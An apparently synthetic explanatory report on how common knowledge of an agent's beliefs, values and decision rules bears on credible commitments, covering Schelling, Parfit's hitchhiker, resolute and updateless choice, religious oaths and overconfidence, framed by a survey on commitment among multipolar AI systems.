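# Common knowledge of an agent's beliefs and values as a condition for credible commitments

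## What makes a commitment credible to others

A commitment binds an agent to a later action that it would otherwise have reason to avoid, such as repaying a loan, keeping a secret, or striking if wages do not rise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats commitment as a way of changing what other people do. This works only if the commitment is credible, which means that the agent's counterparties are confident enough that the agent will keep it to act differently. A counterparty is anyone whose choice depends on whether the agent will keep the commitment, such as a bank deciding on a loan or a government weighing whether a rival would retaliate.

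Many commitments rest on arrangements outside the agent, such as a contract or a deposit, but others rest on the agent's own beliefs and values. A devout witness may keep an oath because she believes that God punishes perjury, and an honest borrower may repay because cheating would trouble him. This report considers the claim that such beliefs and values must be common knowledge to make an agent's commitments credible. Roughly, this means that everyone concerned knows the agent's beliefs and values, knows that the others know them, and so on without end.

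### A loan without a contract

Suppose A can lend money to B and no court will enforce the debt. If A refuses, both get 0. If A lends and B repays, each gets 10. If A lends and B keeps the money, A gets -20 and B gets 25. If B has a conscience that reduces B's payoff from keeping the money by 20, B gets 5 instead of 25.

| | A | B without a conscience | B with a conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
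| A lends, B repays | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A lends, B keeps the money | -20 | 25 | 5 |

If B has no conscience, B will keep the money once A hands it over, because keeping it brings B 25 and repaying brings 10. A can work this out beforehand and so refuses to hand it over, and both end with 0 although both would prefer 10. A promise from B to repay doesn't help, because it leaves these payoffs unchanged.

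The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces the problem to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 addressed the challenge of a "Foole" who thinks it irrational to honour an agreement once the other side has done its part. In 1740, David Hume illustrated the problem with two farmers who need each other's help at harvest and whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer with the later crop expects no help once her neighbour's corn is in, so she gives none, and both lose part of their harvest.

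A conscience lowers the value to B of keeping the money by 20, from 25 to 5. Repaying is worth 10, so B repays, as B would with any reduction greater than 15. But A has to decide whether to lend before B acts, and A cannot observe B's conscience. If A assigns probability p to repayment, A's expected gain from lending is 10p - 20(1 - p) = 30p - 20, which is positive only if p is greater than 2/3. For example, A expects to lose 2 by lending if p = 0.6 and to gain 1 if p = 0.7.

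The threshold depends only on A's stakes. It equals A's possible loss divided by the sum of A's possible loss and possible gain, or 20/30. B's conscience can affect A's decision only through p.

Game theorists model A's uncertainty by giving B a type, a full description of B's private features, and having others assign probabilities to the possible types. The loan example needs only two types, a borrower whose conscience costs 20 and a borrower with no conscience. Real populations vary more finely. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, modeled each player as placing a weight on the opponent's income, which could express altruism or spite. The weight was private and differed from person to person, and Levine estimated its distribution in the population from the results of laboratory bargaining games. A might know that distribution well and still not know where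 this borrower falls in it.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why someone would want to be bound, and later work builds on his answer. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers a buyer and a seller haggling over a price. Any price between the least the seller will take and the most the buyer will pay is better for both than no sale. If both know this range, then they also know that at any price inside it, at least one of them would have been willing to concede more, so nothing in the situation settles the price. Schelling's solution was that the advantage goes to whoever gives up the freedom to retreat: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

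His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can declare that he will go no higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who sees the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

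In several examples, Schelling made a commitment's success depend on the other side recognising it. He held that a commitment the other side cannot see or understand gives up flexibility needlessly. The buyer's bet works if the seller can plainly see it. A driver who has sped up and can no longer stop gets the right of way if the other driver realises this, but otherwise a crash is likely.

The house buyer binds himself against the seller's interest, whereas in the loan the counterparty wants the agent bound. Schelling described commitments of this second kind as promises, which people need whenever an agreement leaves one side an incentive to cheat. He noted that textbooks list "the right to be sued" among a corporation's legal privileges. The right looks like a liability once a suit arises, but without it the corporation could not have borrowed. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would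 like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise silence, but both may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding and find none. B, who lacks a conscience, is in much the same position as the prisoner and does not get the loan because B cannot commit to repaying it.

Schelling had the idea before he had a theory for it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that it came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he constantly saw it at work. His essay on the idea became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

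### Devices outside the agent and features inside it

The standard example of a commitment device comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. One driver can commit to not swerving by pulling off her steering wheel and throwing it out of the window in full view of the other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, list commercial examples such as agents sent to negotiate under irreversible instructions, prices announced in newspapers, money-back guarantees and legal contracts. They work out mathematically what such devices can achieve and leave questions of psychology to future work.

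A counterparty can at least inspect an external commitment device, but may also be able to undo it. Schelling noted of the house buyer's bet that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, warning that the house will otherwise sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or persuade.

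A conscience involves no third party who could be paid off. If B's guilt would be as bad for B as losing 20, keeping the money is worth 5 to B, the same as if a court imposed a penalty of 20. But A can read a contract and ask a lawyer whether the courts will enforce it, whereas to judge B's conscience, A has only B's word and whatever else A has learned about B.

Schelling's essay also includes an internal feature of this kind, though he did not treat it separately. He imagined a population in which some people belong to a cult whose members regard the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A member who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, while an outsider who names a figure is only bargaining. Membership is an advantage in a negotiation even though nothing outside the member's head need enforce the words. According to Schelling, this advantage depends on everyone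 knowing who belongs to the cult, and on others knowing that they know it. He also discussed values when he wrote about threats. Someone who threatens mutual harm might pretend that his desire for revenge outweighs the damage to himself, an option that Schelling thought was most available to people who really are vengeful.

Whether a feature counts as external can depend on whose commitment is in question. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two divorcing spouses can each be cooperative or aggressive. Each does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching. The lawyer's temperament is internal to the lawyer but serves the client as an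 external commitment device. The arrangement works because the lawyers know each other's types, which Kalai and colleagues stipulate in a parenthesis. The example therefore assumes the information that A lacks about B.

### The claim and the knowledge it asks for

The claim about common knowledge goes back to Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of commitment methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, had published it by December 2020. Leskelä asks how several powerful AI systems could make binding agreements without an authority above them. Most of the survey concerns means such as readable source code, arbitrators, automatic devices and delegation, but one paragraph near the end discusses the agents themselves. Leskelä writes that their epistemic features (what they believe, know or are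 unaware of) and their normative features (their moral values or decision rules) "can make their commitments more credible, if these features are common knowledge." The examples are the religious notions with which human cultures have signalled commitment, and agents that come to value transparency for its own sake or choose to stick to their commitments. Leskelä cautions that choosing to adhere to commitments does not in itself make them credible to outsiders, though the choice may have sources in the agent's history that others can verify.

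Leskelä uses "if" in that sentence, which makes a weaker claim than "only if". A feature can add credibility if it is common knowledge, but a lesser degree of shared knowledge might also be enough. The caution comes closer to the stronger claim because it implies that a value needs something beyond itself before it influences anyone else, though it doesn't follow that this must be common knowledge. Leskelä neither argues for the condition nor defines "common knowledge", which in everyday English means what most people know.

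In game theory, a fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if every member also knows that every member knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may suppose that she alone knows. When one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late again, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

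The formal definition builds the hierarchy in steps. K1 means that everyone in the group knows the fact, K2 means that everyone knows that K1 holds, and in general Km means that everyone knows that K(m-1) holds. The fact is common knowledge if Km holds for every whole number m. For B's conscience to be common knowledge between A and B, A must know of it, B must know that A knows, A must know that B knows that A knows, and so on without end. Game theorists have also defined weaker versions that require a high enough probability instead of knowledge.

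In the standard formal treatment, nobody can know something false, so if it is common knowledge that B has a conscience, then B has one. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, later called the term "unfortunate" because what he had analysed need not be knowledge or even true. The loan does not require knowledge either, since A's threshold is a probability and A can pass it because of a mistaken belief.

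### Being bound, being believed and being shown to be bound

Whether an agent is bound does not depend on what others know about it. B with the conscience repays whether or not anyone suspects it of having one. Leskelä grants that an agent could also commit itself inwardly to carrying out a threat even if the target never listened, although this would be unwise. Commitments made through machinery can be hidden too. Leskelä mentions nuclear control systems, presumably built in the Soviet Union during the Cold War, that sensors alone could trigger, and calls the decision to tell outsiders so little about them inexplicable. Such a system binds the state that builds it but cannot deter a rival who has not heard of it, so hidden commitments are a problem for machinery as well as for values and beliefs.

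Credibility depends on what others believe, so a promise can be credible and still worthless. A persuasive borrower with no conscience may raise A's probability of repayment to 0.9, get the loan, and keep the money. Leskelä's term "commitment ability" excludes this case, because it means the ability to give others a picture of one's future behaviour that matches one's own, and a bluffer tries to give them a different one. The picture can be probabilistic. A borrower who repays four times in five, and whom A expects to repay four times in five, has commitment ability in this sense and also gets the loan, since 4/5 is above 2/3.

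An agent shows that it is bound by giving counterparties evidence that an unbound agent could not easily produce. Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false. A reputable doctor can vouch for a person's health, and audited books can establish a firm's income. The house buyer in Schelling's example makes it true that he will not pay more than $16,000, and then only has to show that it is true. Internal features such as conscience are harder to use than contracts, largely because nobody audits them.

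People do believe in one another's honesty without proof of this kind. Leskelä remarks that lending an expensive camera to a sibling seems less risky than lending it to a stranger, and attributes this to the likelihood of frequent dealings in the future. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, objected that a sibling is by default better aligned with the lender and more trustworthy. Probably both the expected dealings and the sibling's character matter in most families. Either way, the lender is likely to get the camera back, and doesn't seem to need a view about what the sibling knows about what the lender knows.

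A lends when A's own probability of repayment exceeds 2/3, regardless of what B thinks A knows, so this decision does not require common knowledge. But Schelling added that people must be *known to know* who belongs to the cult, so higher levels of knowledge may matter in some situations. We still need to find out which situations these are and how many levels they require.

Common knowledge of B's conscience is not enough to make B's commitment credible. Suppose B's conscience reduces the value of keeping the money by only 12, and this is common knowledge between A and B. Keeping the money is then worth 13 to B, still more than the 10 from repaying, so A expects B to keep it and refuses the loan.

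## How values, decision rules and beliefs can bind an agent

In the loan example, B gains 15 by cheating, so a conscience binds B if it makes cheating worse for B by more than 15. Conscience is a value, and it changes how good or bad the results are for B. A belief can bind B without changing what B wants, for example if B expects a god to punish the theft. A decision rule changes neither B's wants nor B's expectations. B still sees that keeping the money would be better for B, but repays because of how B makes choices. Philosophers argue most about decision rules, because it is hard to see how a rational agent could recognise the better option and turn it down.

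### Conscience, guilt and promises

Like guilt, concern for A can bind B. Suppose B counts each unit A gains or loses as w units of B's own. Repaying is then worth 10 + 10w to B and keeping the money is worth 25 - 20w, so B repays if w is greater than 1/2. But benevolence gives B no special regard for the promise, so B may instead give the money to a third person who needs it more than A does.

Guilt may also depend on what the other person expected. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) surveys a branch of game theory in which people care directly about their own or others' beliefs. A common model of guilt assumes that B loses θ units for every unit by which A's payoff falls short of what A expected. If A lends and thinks that B will repay with probability p, A expects to gain 30p - 20. If B keeps the money, A gets -20, a shortfall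 of 30p. B cannot observe p and has to estimate it. If the estimate is q, B repays when 30θq is greater than 15, which means θq is greater than 1/2. A borrower with θ = 0.6 repays if q = 0.9 and keeps the money if q = 0.7.

Values usually bind their holder regardless of what others think, but this kind of guilt is an exception, because B feels bound only if B believes that A trusts B. The loan is some evidence of that trust. A lends only if p is greater than 2/3, so a borrower who assumes that A has thought the matter through can infer that q should be at least 2/3. Any borrower with θ above 3/4 will then repay.

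Other people keep promises because they value keeping their word, and experimenters have tried to separate this motive from the wish not to disappoint others. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), found that promises made strangers in a laboratory more cooperative. Their explanation was that a promise raises the other person's expectations, and people feel guilty about disappointing them. Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested this explanation. Pairs of participants exchanged messages, and then one of each pair decided whether to give up some money so that the other would probably gain more. Before the decision, Vanberg switched some of the partners without telling the recipients, so some decision-makers faced a stranger who had received a promise from someone else. Decision-makers were less generous to these strangers than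 to people they had personally made a promise to, although they thought both groups expected about the same. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer later found, in *Promises and Expectations* (2017), that people who have made a promise also respond to how much the other person is counting on it. Both motives are probably common.

Caring about keeping promises binds a borrower more reliably than a dislike of disappointing people does. Cheating a lender who expects not to be repaid doesn't disappoint them, so a borrower with only that dislike is free to do it, but one who cares about keeping promises still repays.

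Valuing transparency for its own sake, which Leskelä mentions in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, stops an agent from hiding its intentions but does not determine what they are. If B values transparency and has no conscience, B will admit before the loan that it means to keep the money, and A will refuse to lend. Valuing transparency helps B only if B also has some reason to repay. It does rule out cheating that depends on concealment, such as keeping the money and claiming to have lost it.

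### Anger, gratitude and honour

Threats also need something to bind the agent, because carrying one out usually hurts the person who made it. Suppose a miller can divert a stream away from a farmer's land, so that he gains 10 and she loses 10. The farmer can respond by burning down his mill, in which case he loses 30 and she loses another 5. If she cares only about her own losses, she will not burn it, because the water is already gone and the fire would only add to them. But suppose she is so angry that each unit the miller loses is worth half a unit to her. Burning the mill is then worth 15 to her and she loses only 5, so she does it, as she would at any weight above 1/6.

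The farmer's threat can work because her anger depends on what the miller does. If she had always hated him, with the same weight of one half, she would burn his mill whether or not he diverted the stream, so he would have no reason to leave the water alone. A threat works only if the agent will do harm when the other side refuses and will hold back when it complies. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, called stable goodwill or ill will towards particular people "affections" and responses to what those people do "passions". Gratitude, like anger, is a passion, and it can support a promise in the same way if receiving the loan raises B's concern for A above 1/2. Hirshleifer had already made the argument for anger and gratitude in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987).

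Affection can also bring about cooperation, but the order of moves matters a great deal. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1974 that a selfish child may act in the interest of the whole family if a loving parent distributes the family's income afterwards. Suppose a son can either earn 6 while his mother earns 4, or earn 4 while she earns 12. If she will divide the total equally at the end, he gets 5 from the first option and 8 from the second, so he picks the second, which is better for the family. If she gives him his share beforehand, he picks the first, because he earns more from it. Hirshleifer used Shakespeare's *King Lear* as a case in which benevolence fails to bring about cooperation. Lear gives his kingdom to two of his daughters at the start and has nothing left to reward or punish them with.

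Hirshleifer added that such emotions can survive in evolution only if they make the emotional person materially better off, not just more satisfied. The farmer's anger meets this condition if it usually keeps the water flowing. When the water stops anyway, she loses 15, while a calmer farmer would have lost 10.

The economist Robert Frank developed these ideas into a general theory in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, describes the theory as saying that guilt restrains people when they calculate that cheating would benefit them, and that anger makes them punish cheats even when they calculate that they would lose too much by doing so. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, compare this to fear. A fear of heights may stop someone from boarding a plane she wants to board, although she can give no good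 reason for the fear and would prefer not to have it. An emotion can hold people to a course of action in the same way, even if they don't know that it has a strategic use.

There is good evidence that people will give up money to punish others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a pot of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Reed and DeScioli note that responders frequently reject offers of less than half, even if they made no threat beforehand. *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games* sets out a formal theory of people who give up material gains to punish others. Making a threat might even strengthen the anger behind it. *Credible Threats* (2025) combines a theory and an experiment in which spoken threats affect behaviour through frustration and anger. Once the farmer has warned the miller, she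 may come to expect that he will leave the stream alone, and so be angrier when he diverts it than if she had never raised the subject.

However, emotions do not bind an agent absolutely. Reed and DeScioli describe them as sensitive to costs and benefits: starving people fear dangerous prey less, and a lizard considers the distance to its shelter when deciding whether to flee from a predator. Anger may well work the same way. If burning the mill cost the farmer 16 instead of 5, her anger would not be enough to make her do it. Anger also cools, so it is better suited to threats that the agent would carry out at once than to threats to act next year.

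Honour can outlast anger as a motive for revenge because it makes doing nothing shameful, whereas anger makes hurting the other person attractive. If leaving the miller unpunished would cause the farmer shame equal to a loss of 8, she prefers to lose 5 by burning the mill, even if she is no longer angry. Some of the shame may come from her neighbours' contempt, which is an external sanction. Only the shame she would feel if nobody else knew counts as a value of her own.

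A value can also bind by making an agent care less about something. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies players who treat different payoffs as the same. In its first example, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 11 and leaves the other with 0. Someone who sees no difference between 10 and 11 gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, but will still defect against a defector because 1 is better than 0. Two such players can therefore cooperate in equilibrium, because neither has a reason to switch. Similarly, a car buyer may regard $20,000 and $22,000 as equally unacceptable so that the dealer offers something closer to $16,000.

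Indifference between payoffs of 10 and 11 binds players less than a conscience would. It gives them no reason to defect or to cooperate, so their choice depends on something else, perhaps habit or a slight preference for being decent.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard case for discussing decision rules comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He cannot pay her now, but he promises her a large reward if she takes him home. He never does anything he expects to be worse for himself, and he can never lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he would break the promise. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert.

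Suppose getting home is worth 1,000 to the man and the reward would cost him 100. He would accept 900 instead of the 0 he gets in the desert. But when the time comes to pay, he chooses between 900 if he pays and 1,000 if he doesn't. His honesty about his intentions hurts him, since a good liar might have got the ride.

If the man hated breaking promises more than he hated losing 100, he would pay and the problem would disappear. But this solution changes his values. Defenders of special decision rules want to show that he could pay even if his values stay the same and he cares only about doing well for himself.

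### Plans, dispositions and policies

Edward McClennen proposed one such rule for dealing with future temptation, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out because it is his plan. If the man in the desert is resolute, he rides home and pays. McClennen contrasted this with a *sophisticated* chooser, who predicts what he will want to do later and considers only the plans he expects to carry out. If the man is sophisticated, he foresees that he will not pay, concludes that he cannot choose that plan, and can only look for an external device, such as a contract.

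Resolute choice conflicts with what McClennen called separability, the principle that an agent at any later point should choose as it would if the decision had just begun there, with no earlier plan. A man who found himself at home with a stranger asking for 100 would keep the money, so under separability the hitchhiker should keep it too. McClennen rejected the principle on the practical grounds that resolute choosers do better by their own standards and save the cost of contracts and other commitment devices.

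David Gauthier's rule, from *Morals by Agreement* (1986), concerns cooperation with other people. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what is best for itself given what others do. A *constrained maximizer* is disposed to do its part in a joint arrangement, even if it could gain by cheating, provided that two conditions hold. The arrangement must be nearly fair and efficient if everyone takes part, and the agent must expect to do better by cooperating than it would if nobody cooperated. A constrained maximizer therefore defects if it expects too many others to defect.

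Gauthier defends the rule in three steps. First, a person should choose dispositions, as well as actions, by how much they can be expected to benefit that person. Second, if people can recognise one another's dispositions well enough, a constrained maximizer can join profitable arrangements from which others exclude a straightforward maximizer, so it is rational to become a constrained maximizer. Third, if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit accepted that it could be rational to make oneself trustworthy, but he denied the third step. If a man would benefit from becoming someone who acts irrationally, he may have good reason to do so, but his later acts are still irrational.

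Updateless choice goes further than either rule, because it requires the agent to ignore some of what it has learned. A policy specifies what the agent will do in every situation that might arise. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best at the outset and follows it even if later observations make a different action look better. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin write the value of a policy σ as U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o)u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o. Here u(o) is how good an outcome is, and p(σ → o) is its probability if the agent follows the policy.

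They illustrate this with the game of chicken. Alice plays against an opponent who moves first but can perfectly predict her policy. She gets -10 if both dare, and -1 if she swerves after the opponent dares. If her policy is to swerve whenever he dares, he will dare and she gets -1. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he will swerve and she gets 0. An agent who waited for the opponent to dare and then chose the best response would swerve, because -1 is better than -10. An updateless Alice would still dare, so her opponent swerves.

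Now add a probability c that the opponent is crazy and dares no matter what. Always daring is then worth -10c and swerving in response to a dare is worth -1, so Alice should stick to daring only if c is below 1/10. Suppose she initially thinks that c = 0.05. Always daring then has an expected value of -0.5, which is better than -1. If she sees the opponent dare, she can be certain that he is crazy, since a normal opponent would have swerved. The rule still requires her to dare, and they crash. She gets -10 when she could have swerved for -1, because always daring had the higher expected value before she knew which opponent she had.

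In the hitchhiker case, suppose the driver correctly predicts whether the man will pay with probability r. A policy of paying is worth 900r to him, because he gets home only if the driver reads him correctly. A policy of not paying is worth 1,000(1 - r), because he then gets home only if she makes a mistake. Paying is the better policy if r is greater than 10/19, or about 0.53. If the driver is only guessing, r is 1/2 and an updateless man keeps the reward. Updateless choice therefore gives him a reason to pay only if the driver can already read him well enough, whereas a man who cares about keeping promises pays regardless of r.

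Leskelä cites Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) for the idea that a decision-theoretic policy could lead agents to keep their commitments. Drescher discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see inside both boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 only if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees both sums could gain an extra $1,000 by taking both. Drescher argues that the agent should still leave the $1,000, because agents who choose this way are the ones who find the million. The hitchhiker at his front door is in a similar position, except that a person predicted whether he would keep a promise.

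### The objection that a rational agent will reconsider

One objection is that once the hitchhiker is home, paying the driver can no longer affect whether she picks him up, so his best choice is to keep the money. His earlier plan to pay does not seem to change this, since people often drop plans that no longer serve a purpose.

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) makes the objection harder to avoid. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make the person ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, and the person does not have to drink the toxin to get the money. Kavka argued that a rational person could not earn it, because they would know that by the afternoon they would have no reason to drink the toxin, and nobody can sincerely intend to do something they expect to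 have no reason to do. If this is correct, the hitchhiker cannot form the intention that the driver is looking for, even while he is still in the desert.

Supporters of resolute choice and constrained maximization reply that the objection begs the question by assuming that a rational agent should judge each action separately. Agents who do this end up in the desert. If a way of choosing is rational because it serves the agent's ends, then one that predictably leaves the man 900 worse off is unlikely to be rational. The resolute man can reconsider his decision when he gets home. He asks whether his plan was good and whether anything unexpected has happened, and he pays because the plan was good and everything went as he foresaw.

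Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on intention, takes plans seriously but does not accept this. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he argued that people often should stick to a plan when tempted, because they would regret giving in. That reason does not apply to someone who doesn't drink the toxin or to the man who is home with his money, since neither has anything to regret.

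*Assure and Threaten* (1994) revises Gauthier's earlier position. It says an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker's plan passes this test because he ends up with 900 and would otherwise have had 0. The farmer's threat to the miller does not pass, because she loses 15 if she burns the mill after he ignores her warning, and she would have lost only 10 if she had never threatened him. The revised rule therefore binds an agent to its promises but releases it from threats that have failed. An updateless agent remains bound by failed threats, as Alice's crash shows.

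Whether paying is rational matters little to a counterparty. The driver only needs the man to pay, and she would be equally happy if he did so out of stubbornness or confusion. But the philosophical dispute over whether paying is rational could affect what agents do, because a man who relies on a decision rule to keep his promises may stop keeping them if someone persuades him that the rule is mistaken.

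### Gods and oaths

Beliefs about punishment can bind an entirely selfish agent. Suppose B thinks that with probability q a god will punish B for keeping the money, and that the punishment would be as bad as losing L. B repays if qL exceeds 15. A borrower who sees only a 1% chance of punishment will therefore repay if the punishment would be worse than losing 1,500. Religions often describe punishments far worse than any court could impose, so even doubters may have a reason to repay.

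States in the ancient Near East relied on this in their treaties. Magnetti's *Function of the Oath* describes the oath and the resulting sanction of the gods as an essential part of treaty-making there, even though the treaty texts do not always mention it. According to the Collège de France, the oath was so central that people often called an alliance an "oath by the god". Some oaths concerned past conduct. The ruler Išme-Dagan, accused of plundering a city, offered to swear his innocence to the king with whom he wanted an alliance. In promissory oaths, the parties to a treaty named the curses that would follow if they broke their word. No court stood above these kings, so fear of the gods had to help enforce their treaties. Leskelä, who cites a 2016 work by Holslag on such uses of religion, suggests that they may often have worked better than the alternatives then available.

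It is hard to know how much these kings feared their gods, but researchers can test whether such beliefs affect people today. In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, Purzycki and colleagues (2016) studied 591 people in eight communities, including the Hadza of Tanzania and villagers in Fiji, Vanuatu and Siberia. Each person played two games with 30 coins. In one, they divided the coins between themselves and a distant stranger who shared their religion. In the other, they divided the coins between a member of their religion who lived nearby and a distant stranger who shared it.

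For each coin, a player silently picked one of the cups and then rolled a die with two colours. If one colour came up, the player was supposed to put the coin in the chosen cup, and if the other came up, in the other cup. Nobody else knew which cup the player had chosen, so nobody could detect cheating on a single coin. But honest players would put about 15 coins in each cup on average, so the researchers could detect favouritism in the totals. Across some 35,400 coins, players who described their god as more punishing and better informed about human thoughts and actions gave more to the distant strangers.

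UBC's *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature* reports that belief in punishment could apparently account for this result, but belief in divine rewards could not. In an accompanying commentary, Dominic Johnson called the study the most explicit evidence so far that belief in supernatural punishment has helped to increase cooperation.

The game resembles B's situation in that the players could take more for themselves without anyone finding out. But the researchers compared people who already held different beliefs. They controlled for a number of other differences but could not assign beliefs at random. The players also had not promised the strangers anything. The study therefore supports the idea that fear of a god changes what people do in private, but it is weaker evidence that this fear makes them keep their word.

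### Overconfidence, ignorance and irrationality

A mistaken belief can bind an agent even if it has nothing to do with punishment. Albert Kyle and F. Albert Wang showed this for financial markets in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (1997). In their model, two traders have private information about an asset, and one overestimates how accurate his information is, so he trades more aggressively. His rival knows this and trades less, because the price would otherwise move too far against both of them. The overconfident trader can earn more than his rational rival, and more than he would have earned if he had been rational himself.

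Suppose that, in a simpler market, two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price equals 12 minus their total output. If both firms know this, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose one firm wrongly believes that the price equals 15 minus total output, and the other firm knows about this mistake. The overconfident firm makes 6 units and the other cuts its output to 3. The price is 3, so the overconfident firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. The overconfident firm wants to make 6 units because it believes that this is its most profitable output. A correctly informed firm could have announced that it would make 6, but it would have had a reason to cut back once its rival had settled on 3.

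If both firms make the same mistake, each produces 5 units and earns only 10. Each firm does better by being overconfident whatever the other does, but both earn less than if neither were overconfident. In some versions of Kyle and Wang's model, two investment funds likewise both hire overconfident managers, although both would do better with rational ones.

An agent may also benefit from not knowing something. A bank clerk who does not know the safe's combination cannot open it for a robber, even under threat. The clerk's ignorance removes an option, as throwing out the steering wheel does in the game of chicken. Someone who cannot receive or understand a threat is also hard to coerce. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that patients in mental hospitals sometimes seem to cultivate an indifference to injury, or an inability to hear or understand, that makes disciplinary threats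 useless.

Parfit gave an extreme example of this idea, which he called Schelling's answer to armed robbery. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold, threatening to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He soon tells the robber that he loves his children and that the robber should therefore kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. The robber can no longer influence him and can only flee.

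The drug breaks the connection between what the man wants and what he does, without committing him to any particular action. A threat needs this connection to work. For the same reason, the man could not have used the drug to support a promise. Nobody would lend money to someone in this state, because wanting to repay would not make him more likely to do so. Parfit used the case to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, the same point he made against Gauthier about trustworthiness.

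### How the binding can fail

A commitment has to last until the agent must act on it, and beliefs, values and decision rules can each fail before then in different ways. Evidence can correct a false belief. The overconfident firm expects a price of 6 but receives 3, so it should eventually notice its mistake if it keeps selling in the same market. A belief in punishment after death is much harder to disprove, which may be one reason religious beliefs have supported commitments for so long. But people can lose faith without new evidence, and a borrower who has already spent the money has a strong motive to doubt that the god exists.

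Evidence about the world does not refute a value in this way. B's conscience can still bind B after B discovers that no one will ever find out about the theft. But values may change gradually. If B's conscience weakens from 20 to 14 over the life of a long loan, B will not repay, even though B's promise was sincere. People can also rationalize breaking a promise, for example by telling themselves that the lender is rich and will hardly notice the loss.

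An agent can reconsider a decision rule at any time, including when following it would leave the agent worse off. A rule against ever reconsidering would prevent this, but it would also bind the agent to plans made in ignorance. Macé and colleagues think that an updateless agent should revise its policy when it becomes aware of possibilities it had never thought of.

Other people can sometimes release an agent from a commitment. King Francis I of France, captured in battle in 1525, swore an oath to give up Burgundy in exchange for his freedom and left two of his sons as hostages. Once back in France, he refused to hand over Burgundy, and Pope Clement VII absolved him of the oath.

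## Why a hidden value or belief does not change what others do

Agents mostly want to be bound because of how their counterparties will respond. That response depends on what the counterparties believe, and a hidden value or belief does not change what they believe. If these premises are true, counterparties treat an agent with a hidden value the same as an agent without it, and the agent may still lose something by acting on the value.

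### Honour that the challenger cannot see

Suppose a challenger is deciding whether to attack a defender. The challenger gains 10 if the defender does not retaliate and loses 10 if the defender does, so it attacks if it thinks the probability of retaliation is below 1/2. The defender loses 10 if it is attacked and another 5 if it retaliates. A defender that cares only about these losses will not retaliate, but one with a strong enough sense of honour will.

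Suppose three defenders in ten have honour, and the challenger knows this but cannot tell which ones. An attack then gains the challenger 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, so it attacks every defender it meets. A defender with honour gets -15 and a defender without it gets -10. If the challenger could see honour, it would leave the honourable defenders alone and they would get 0. Compared with a defender who lacks honour, an honourable defender is therefore 10 better off if the challenger can see its honour, but 5 worse off if it can't.

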